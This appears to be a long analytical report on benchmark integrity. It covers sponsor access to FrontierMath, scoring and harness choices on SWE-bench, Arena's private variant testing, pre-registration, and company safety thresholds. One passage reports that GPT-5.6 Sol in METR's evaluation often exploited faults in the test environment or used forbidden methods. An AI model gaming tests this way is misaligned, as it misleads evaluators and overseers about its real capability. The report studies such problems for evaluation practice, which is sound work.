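Epoch reports neither difference as statistically significant. The first is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The second is closer to significance, with a p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, but the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A large advantage from access to Tier 4 therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one on the main set remains possible.

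The hidden items may also be harder. Epoch randomly chose which solutions in the main set to withhold, which makes a difference in difficulty less likely. An evaluator can test rival models whose developers have seen none of the items. If those models show the same gap, access is probably not the cause.

Hold-out sets have limits that adding more questions would not remove. OpenAI has the questions for the whole main set, so it could pay mathematicians to work out the missing solutions. Hidden questions can also leak through testing. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's servers, where the developer may record it. And a developer that trains on new problems resembling those it has seen could raise its scores on both the main and hold-out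 sets, leaving no gap between the scores to detect.

### Errors in the answer key

Keeping problems private also makes errors in them harder to find. At launch, Epoch estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, based on a second review of a sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

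Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists OpenAI, whose models are scored on FrontierMath, as a paying client for an audit of the benchmark's data in 2026. OpenAI could already see most of the answer key, while its rivals could not contest the answers because they had never seen them. Still, the results show no sign of favouritism. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

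By September, Tier 4 had little room left to measure progress. OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 private problems. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that OpenAI had meanwhile changed the score in its announcement for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Only a few problems now separate the leading models. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how available models perform. It still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

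Epoch has since turned to problems with no known answer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. No sponsor can see the solutions in advance, but someone still has to choose the problems. Bloom picked these from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty.

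### Possible harms and the evidence for them

OpenAI had access to the problems and could have trained on them, and it promised only verbally not to. The hold-out results show no sign of a large effect from such training. OpenAI could also have run the problems repeatedly during development and kept the model versions that scored best. A promise not to train on the problems does not clearly rule this out, and the hold-out sets are too small to exclude a modest benefit.

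A sponsor can also gain by influencing a benchmark's difficulty, because a product launch benefits most from a test that older models fail and the new model partly passes. OpenAI contributed technical expertise and commissioned the harder tier, but Epoch's published accounts don't describe OpenAI choosing problems to suit its models. Rivals have also done well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the Tier 4 record until January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and Anthropic led in June.

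The evidence is strongest for control over publicity. For six weeks, readers saw an apparently independent test on which every model did poorly. They learned of OpenAI's support only on the day it announced a record score. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was designed to make OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. The dates show that OpenAI controlled when the public could learn of its role, but not that it delayed permission for the sake of the launch.

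The arrangement also harmed contributors, who could not make an informed choice about their work, and damaged the benchmark's credibility. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the group's director concedes that OpenAI's access "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models.

### What the money made possible

Epoch defends taking OpenAI's money by arguing that a benchmark of this size requires substantial resources. It offered mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 problems would have cost $90,000 to $300,000 before reviewers, staff or software. Epoch also argues that industry sponsors make a benchmark more useful to the field. Without OpenAI's money, the public might have had no comparable test of research-level mathematics in 2024, and Epoch could not have published scores on it for OpenAI's rivals.

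The foundation Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $4.1 million in general support in April 2024, though Epoch may have needed it for other work. Schmidt Sciences later paid for the pilot of a successor benchmark, but by then FrontierMath was well known. OpenAI was therefore plausibly the only funder available for the first version.

The need for money justifies accepting a developer as a sponsor, but it doesn't justify secrecy or exclusive access. Epoch got better terms when xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in 2025. It signed no confidentiality agreement, kept full editorial control, and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Testing one model is much cheaper than building a benchmark, so a benchmark's sponsor might demand more in return. Pooling money from several funders would give each sponsor less bargaining power.

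### When a developer curates or retires a test

A developer can also shape a benchmark without commissioning it. OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified from SWE-bench, a larger set of coding tasks built by academic researchers. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of those tasks, then worked with the original researchers to publish 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

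The selection removed tasks that a good solution could fail, which raised OpenAI's score but would also raise any other capable developer's. The technical reason for removing them was sound, and there was also a safety reason, because OpenAI used the benchmark to judge whether its models could work autonomously, and broken tasks would have made them look less capable than they were. Everyone could inspect the 500 tasks, so OpenAI had no exclusive access to the answers.

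OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark in February 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI also recommended that other developers stop reporting scores on it. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working code. It also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some of the original fixes from memory.

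At the time, an Anthropic model held the top reported score, 80.9%, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's best. OpenAI had recently announced a record on SWE-bench Pro, the test it recommended instead. The change therefore suited OpenAI, but others can check its technical case without trusting its motives, because the tasks are public. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, leaving little room to measure progress. Developers had also run the benchmark in different ways, which made small differences between their scores hard to interpret.

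The audit started with tasks a model had failed, so OpenAI was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. Auditing a random sample would have given a fairer picture of the whole benchmark. OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that it was willing to criticise a test it had just promoted, but a developer was still deciding which test the field should use.

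OpenAI has more control over GDPval, which it built itself and released in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Other professionals compared each model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and kept the rest private.

In the first GDPval results, graders rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as equal to or better than the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, a higher share than for any OpenAI model. OpenAI has since used GDPval to promote its own products, and announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

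Keeping most of the tasks private makes technical sense, because models could otherwise train on them. But OpenAI has access to the private tasks and can use them during development, while its rivals have only the public portion. The risk of contamination doesn't justify leaving the private set with one of the companies being scored. An outside organisation could hold those tasks and run every company's models on them.

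### Terms to ask for

A benchmark maker has the most bargaining power before it accepts any money. The contract should let it disclose, from the first announcement, who the sponsor is and what the sponsor can access. Contributors need the same information before they start work. Epoch now promises both, and its funding page lists its industry clients.

The benchmark maker should own the items so that it can correct them, share them with auditors and offer them to other developers without asking the sponsor. If a sponsor must see some items, a written agreement should ban it from using them to train a model or to choose between versions of one. Outsiders can't easily check compliance, but the benchmark maker would have an agreement to enforce.

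A developer's rivals should get the same access on the same terms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for Open Problems, a set of unsolved research problems, offers one example. Epoch publishes the problems, charges for the programs that check solutions, and promises uniform, non-exclusive access. OpenAI is on the client list for these programs, but its competitors can buy them too. A high fee could still exclude universities and small companies, so the benchmark maker should publish the price.

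Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, a US university admissions test, for example, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. FrontierMath's error rate shows that an AI benchmark also needs outside reviewers who can inspect the hidden answers under a confidentiality agreement. The sponsor should not choose these reviewers.

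The benchmark maker should state in advance when it will correct or retire the test. One possible rule is to act when outside reviewers find faults in more than 10% of a random sample of items, including ones that models passed, or when the leading models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. The right threshold depends on the test, but setting it early prevents a developer from raising the test's flaws only after a rival takes the lead. For Open Problems, Epoch removes each problem once someone solves it. It also listed in advance the circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, such as a brute-force search on a supercomputer or an existing result that already contained most of the solution.

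## Fixing how a benchmark is run, scored and reported

Even when a benchmark's tasks and answers are settled, the people running it decide which tasks to include, how many times a model may try each one, which tools it gets and which results to publish. A company can change any of these and report a higher score for the same model.

### The same test at three companies

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI created and later dropped, contains 500 tasks. The leading developers ran it in different ways:

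| Model | Tasks run | Trials averaged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | 4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 |
| Google's Gemini 3 | apparently 500 | 10 |

OpenAI kept using its 477 tasks for later models, while Anthropic changed its method with nearly every release. Anthropic ran 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6, so a comparison with Opus 4.5 involves changes to both the model and the setup.

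A company may have a good reason to skip tasks, such as trouble running them reliably on its computers, but skipping them still affects the score. Suppose a model solves 382 of 477 tasks, or 80%. On the full 500, it would score 76.4% if it failed all 23 omitted tasks and 81% if it solved them all. That range is wider than the lead an Anthropic model held over OpenAI's best model when OpenAI dropped the benchmark.

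Averaging more runs makes a benchmark score vary less but does not change its expected value. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 400. Its score on a single run will typically vary by about 1 percentage point. Averaging five runs reduces this to about 0.45 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.2. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 tasks.

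The rule for combining several tries matters more, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has an independent 55% chance of solving any task on each try. With one try per task, A is expected to score 60% and B 55%. If a task counts as solved when at least one of two tries succeeds, A still scores 60%, but B's expected score rises to about 80%.

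| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four tries | 60% | 55% |
| At least one success in four tries | 60% | 96% |
| Success on all four tries | 60% | 9% |

A programmer who can check each answer and try again might prefer B, while someone who wants to leave a system unattended would do better with A.

Developers have changed these rules between models too. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI let o1 produce 64 answers to each question and scored the most common one. For o3 it used eight answers. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped this method and let the model use tools, though it warned against comparing those results directly with results obtained without tools.

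### When a developer brings its own tools

Developers have a reasonable objection to comparing models in a common harness. They train their models to work with particular tools, so a model may do badly in a plain harness because the tools are unfamiliar. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written by the government institutes that ran the joint exercises described earlier, partly accepts this argument. It recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but letting the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce them, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

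But a developer can also adjust its harness until it suits one particular test. The network therefore advises evaluators to experiment freely on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on a separate 70% to 80%, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and holding items back makes the final score less precise. If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If the evaluator keeps only 100 of those tasks for the final score, the standard error rises to 4 points, which is too large to distinguish models with similar scores.

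An evaluator can report scores from both the developer's harness and a standard one instead of choosing between them. ARC Prize did this for GPT-6 Astra, and Arena, a popular ranking website, did the same for coding. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex harness on July 10, 2026, and added a standard entry on July 31. The score with the developer's harness is a better guide than the standard score to what customers using those tools will get, and to what the model could do if someone wanted to misuse it. The difference between the two scores also shows how much of a score comes from the tools.

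### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model itself works. To estimate it, an evaluator runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve such as

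P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

The estimate can depend heavily on a few long tasks. Suppose β is 1 and the evaluator fits the curve using only tasks that take people 16 hours. If the model solves 40% of them, H is about 11 hours. If it solves 90%, H is 144 hours, far longer than any task the evaluator has tested.

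METR ran into this problem because GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task had forbidden. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate then depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
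| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model broke the rules as failures. This gives the model no credit for cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and the result is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

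METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not expect the model to fully automate AI research, and did not think the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Without a robust measurement, METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's own model was being scored, and the company also had a right to review the report.

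METR was right to publish all three figures. If it had given only the first, readers would have seen a fairly ordinary estimate and missed how much depended on one scoring decision. Someone who wanted to make the model look dangerous or impressive could have published only the last. Another option is to repair the faulty tasks and rerun them. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so clearer instructions might also help.

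### A leaderboard's private tests

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the results of these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates players' strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles.

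*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's published data left out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They also found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for images. The models' answers can be wrong, and the researchers could not identify who made 14 other models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks.

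Meta ran its tests shortly before it released Llama 4. Arena let providers withdraw private models without publishing their scores. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download, which was different from the one voters had been judging.

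Providers also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of the data and Google's for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. The highest daily share of battles they recorded for a single model was about 34% for OpenAI and Google, and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These peaks overstate the usual difference, because they come from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day and a company with more models has more chances of an unusually high share. But chance alone would not plausibly produce a tenfold gap.

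More battles give a company more examples of what Arena's users ask. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to that model, while other providers could request only 20% of the data involving theirs. Private tests bring in still more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

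To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using another AI model as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The Arena data improved the models' answers to Arena-style prompts but not their general knowledge as measured by MMLU, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

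Arena had also stopped showing many models. It listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles in March and April 2025 without an announcement. The share affected was slightly higher for open-weight models (87.8%) than for proprietary ones (80%). A model removed early can have a misleading score, because users' prompts change and it isn't tested on the new ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

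The researchers also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could withdraw the lower score would have moved up the ranking in both cases, and in the first case it would have done so without improving the model.

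### What the best of several tries gains

The gain from picking the best result comes partly from luck. Suppose a company submits several equally good models and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the chance that ten scores all are is 0.933^10, or about 50%. On average, the best of ten scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value and the best of 27 is about 2.0, so the first few extra tries help the most.

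For Arena, the size of the error depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that a model facing equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes. The average gain from luck alone would then be:

| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 points | 13 points |

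A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of battles. That is a small advantage for a user, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary benchmarks. If a model's score varies by 1 percentage point from run to run, a company that publishes the best of five runs will report a score about 1.2 points higher, on average, than one that publishes the mean.

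Variants usually also differ in quality, in which case the best score partly reflects a better model. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner would score about 42 points above the group's average. About 38 of those points would come from choosing a variant that Arena's users really prefer, and about 4 from luck.

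A gain from luck disappears when new people vote on the chosen model, while a real improvement remains. But a variant that wins more votes on Arena may still be no better at a customer's work, as the training experiment suggests. The comparison with rivals can also be unfair. If a competitor had equally good variants but entered one at random, it would expect to finish 42 points behind, although it could narrow the gap by using its own tests to choose its entry.

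### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the platform's earlier name, disputes most of these findings.

LMArena's strongest objection concerns the benefit of private testing. An early version of the study's simulation showed a gain of about 100 points, which LMArena attributed to an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note, adds that the simulation confused luck with choosing a truly better model, and that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena's own simulation of identical models found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

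LMArena is right about luck, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. For 50 identical models, the method behind the table above gives a gain of about 14 points, and an approximation in the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 18. The paper's main text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants that differ in quality, although its summary box still gives about 100 points for ten. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much real variants differ, and only the companies and LMArena have the scores needed to settle it.

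LMArena also objects to the test with identical copies because the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. They do overlap, and the 17-point difference is ordinary chance variation. But this doesn't refute the criticism, since a company that can withdraw its lower score benefits from such variation. The 38-point difference between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so users probably did prefer one version to the other.

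On favouritism, LMArena says any provider could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already said that Cohere's private tests were run for their study and were the first it had run. They found only six of Cohere's models across both leaderboards, so their figures for other companies may also be too low.

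LMArena denies having an unstated policy, pointing out that it published rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that all providers could test several variants. The earlier rules had evidently not made this clear, and a small laboratory that didn't know about the option couldn't use it.

The dispute over open models is mostly about what counts as "open". LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for their share and said it was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models with fully open-source licences. Adding the open-weight models in the study's data brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena says it samples models unequally because showing the best ones more often, whoever made them, gives users a better experience.

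LMArena is also right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard by an AI judge, not by human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena-style prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such data helps on similar prompts, but weaker evidence of how far a model would rise on the leaderboard.

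### What Arena has changed

Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. Since July 2025 it has recorded changes to its methods in a public log, and it now publishes a list of retired models. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough new votes. Arena's April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, tells all providers that they can test several variants. A company that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

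If Arena combines new votes with old ones, the effect of luck fades only slowly. Suppose the best of 27 variants gained 22 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes. After 2,000 more votes, about 7 of those points would remain. Counting only the new votes would remove the lucky gain at once. Arena can do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

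Arena has not adopted the most important recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants. Providers still receive the results privately and can withdraw a model during testing. Singh and colleagues also suggested a public limit, such as three variants at a time, but Arena's policy mentions only the capacity of its system. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version that also covers AI agents, keeps these rules.

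Arena now adjusts its calculations so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. Companies still get unequal amounts of data, because a model that appears in more battles receives more prompts. Arena also continues to share conversations with companies that test unreleased models.

Arena has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service for AI laboratories and other businesses reached $100 million in annualized revenue eight months after its launch. Some of Arena's customers may therefore be companies that would dislike having their weaker scores published.

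### Committing to a method in advance

Pre-registration means recording the question, method and scoring rule before anyone sees a result. For a benchmark, the record should include the exact version of the model, the tasks, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of trials and the rule for combining their results. It should also include how many variants the developer will test and which result will be the headline.

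The record also needs rules for things that go wrong. A company might plan ten runs and lose three to computer faults. If it can report any five of the remaining seven, it can choose the best five. A rule written beforehand could require it to report all seven and explain what happened to the other three. METR's standard treatment of rule-breaking runs served a similar purpose, because it set which of the three estimates would be the normal one before anyone knew how much they would differ.

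The International Network describes a process for reviewing and approving both the planned experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator gets access to the model. Writing the draft with blanks for the numbers makes it harder to change the interpretation after the results come in. Evaluators can still revise a prompt or scoring guide if early results show that it doesn't work, but they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

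In medicine, researchers running a clinical trial are supposed to register in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or days in hospital, but nobody enforces these plans. The aim is to keep researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the ones that favour the treatment. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked trials in five leading medical journals that had endorsed a common reporting standard. They compared each published article with the trial's earlier plan and wrote to the journal whenever the two didn't match.

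According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a check of 67 trials from late 2015 and early 2016 found that 58 (87%) were misreported. The researchers left out 354 outcomes they had planned to report and added 357 new ones without disclosing this (about five of each per trial). The trials appeared in prestigious journals that had promised to prevent such misreporting.

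The study is good evidence that a public plan and a promise are not enough, and that someone has to compare the plan with the report and be able to act on any difference. It doesn't show that registration is useless, because it had no comparison group of unregistered trials, which might have been worse. The checkers could find the changes only because the researchers had written down a plan. The totals also combine each trial's main outcome with its less important ones, and some of the changes may have been harmless.

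A benchmark operator can enforce a registered plan more easily than a medical journal can. A journal sees a trial after it has finished, while an operator that runs the tests itself knows every model a company has submitted and can refuse to list a score that doesn't match the plan. Arena already refuses to pause or end a test of a public model once it has begun, and it could extend that rule to private variants. Enforcement works less well when companies run a benchmark on their own computers, because they can practise there before registering anything.

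### Publishing every run

The simplest remedy for selective reporting is to publish every result. Companies can fairly object that an early score could reveal an unannounced product, and that the threat of publicity might stop them from seeking useful feedback. A benchmark operator could meet this objection by keeping the scores private until the company releases one of the tested models, then publishing all the scores under anonymous labels.

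If even that is too much, the operator could publish the number of variants, which readers need in order to adjust for luck. If a score is the best of 27, each with a standard error of 11 points, luck raises it by an average of up to 22 points, and by less if the variants differ in quality.

To check how an evaluator handled difficult cases, outsiders need the raw logs as well as the scores. These logs record the model's inputs, its answers and its actions in the test environment. The International Network advises evaluators to keep them, along with the model version, the settings and the version of the test software. It also recommends labelling each run as a trial of the equipment, a tuning run or part of the final test. If an AI model graded the answers, the evaluator should keep the grading model's logs too.

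With such records, an outsider could apply a different definition of rule-breaking to GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and calculate a fourth estimate. Incomplete data limit what outsiders can check. Arena, for example, has released its ranking software and part of its data, and says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data excluded private battles, so an auditor could recalculate the public scores but couldn't find out how many variants a company had withdrawn.

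Some logs can't be published in full because they would reveal hidden questions or personal details from users' conversations. Evaluators can publish these logs with the sensitive parts removed and show the complete versions to the outside reviewers who check a benchmark's hidden answers. The evaluated company shouldn't decide which runs the reviewers receive.

Outsiders also need to know whether a result holds under different scoring rules. Readers can be fairly confident in a ranking if the same model leads whether the evaluator counts the average try, the best try or only tasks the model solves every time. If the order changes, as it did for models A and B above, the report should explain which rule suits which use. But an evaluator who publishes a dozen versions without naming a main one makes it easy for every company to advertise the version it wins. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing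 the main rule in advance and reporting the others beside it.

The same approach works when an evaluator finds a fault in its scoring rule after publishing results. In September 2026, Arena changed how it measures whether an AI agent follows a user's directions. The old score measured only how well an agent recovered after a user corrected it, so an agent that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena noted that the newest leading models needed fewer corrections and that the old score didn't reflect this. The reason for the change is sound, but Arena knew which models it would help. It explained the new method and promised to recalculate earlier scores. Showing the old and new scores side by side for a few months would let readers see which models gained.

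## Setting the pass mark in safety evaluations

A safety evaluation has to end in a decision, such as whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they make these decisions. A framework names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, explains what evidence would show that a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards that follow. The company whose model is being evaluated usually writes all four parts.

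Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic filters out dangerous requests, limits who can bypass the filters and protects the weights from theft.

No test directly measures whether a model gives significant help towards building a weapon. Suppose 30% of novices complete a related laboratory task on their own and 45% complete it with the model's help. Someone has to decide whether a 15-point gain counts as that much help. The decision is easy if the model fails even the simple parts of the task, but it depends much more on judgement once models pass the simple tests. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

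### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define them differently. The companies often revise the documents that set these thresholds, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
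| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": each researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google, September 2025 | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Internal governance bodies |

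If AI had tripled a company's progress, the company could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's "Critical" one, and it could have argued either way about whether it had crossed Google's. OpenAI's baseline is progress in 2024, while Anthropic's is progress before AI contributed much to research.

The consequences differ too. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and for a "Critical" model it also requires them during development. Google reviews the case for safety before release and, for its research thresholds, also before large-scale internal use. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also lists stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it can't commit to taking them on its own.

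### How one threshold changed

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times:

| Date | Change | Models' position at the time | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development | Below it, in Anthropic's judgement | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
| March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | Below both, in Anthropic's judgement | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
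| February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said the entry-level threshold was getting harder to rule out | One company can't make the industry safe by itself, and fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid |
| April 2026 | Specified that progress itself must double, not researchers' productivity | Not stated | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 8, 2026 | Excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes | METR later found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by July 15 | The threshold is meant to capture progress that keeps accelerating |

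Anthropic revised its policy in February, after a model had approached the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced that rule with more flexible responses. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

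Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. Reaching the old policy's threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that it had addressed the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. The current policy covers that risk under a separate threshold, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard recommended for that threshold but doesn't guarantee it.

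The July revision is harder to judge. Suppose AI capabilities improve by 10 units a year, as they did in the past, but would improve by only 5 without AI's help. AI has then doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before, so this does not cross the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating, which is a sound reason for the change if the aim is to detect runaway improvement. But the change also made the threshold harder to reach a week before the date that METR's review covered.

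*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In the public risk report, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" accelerated research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

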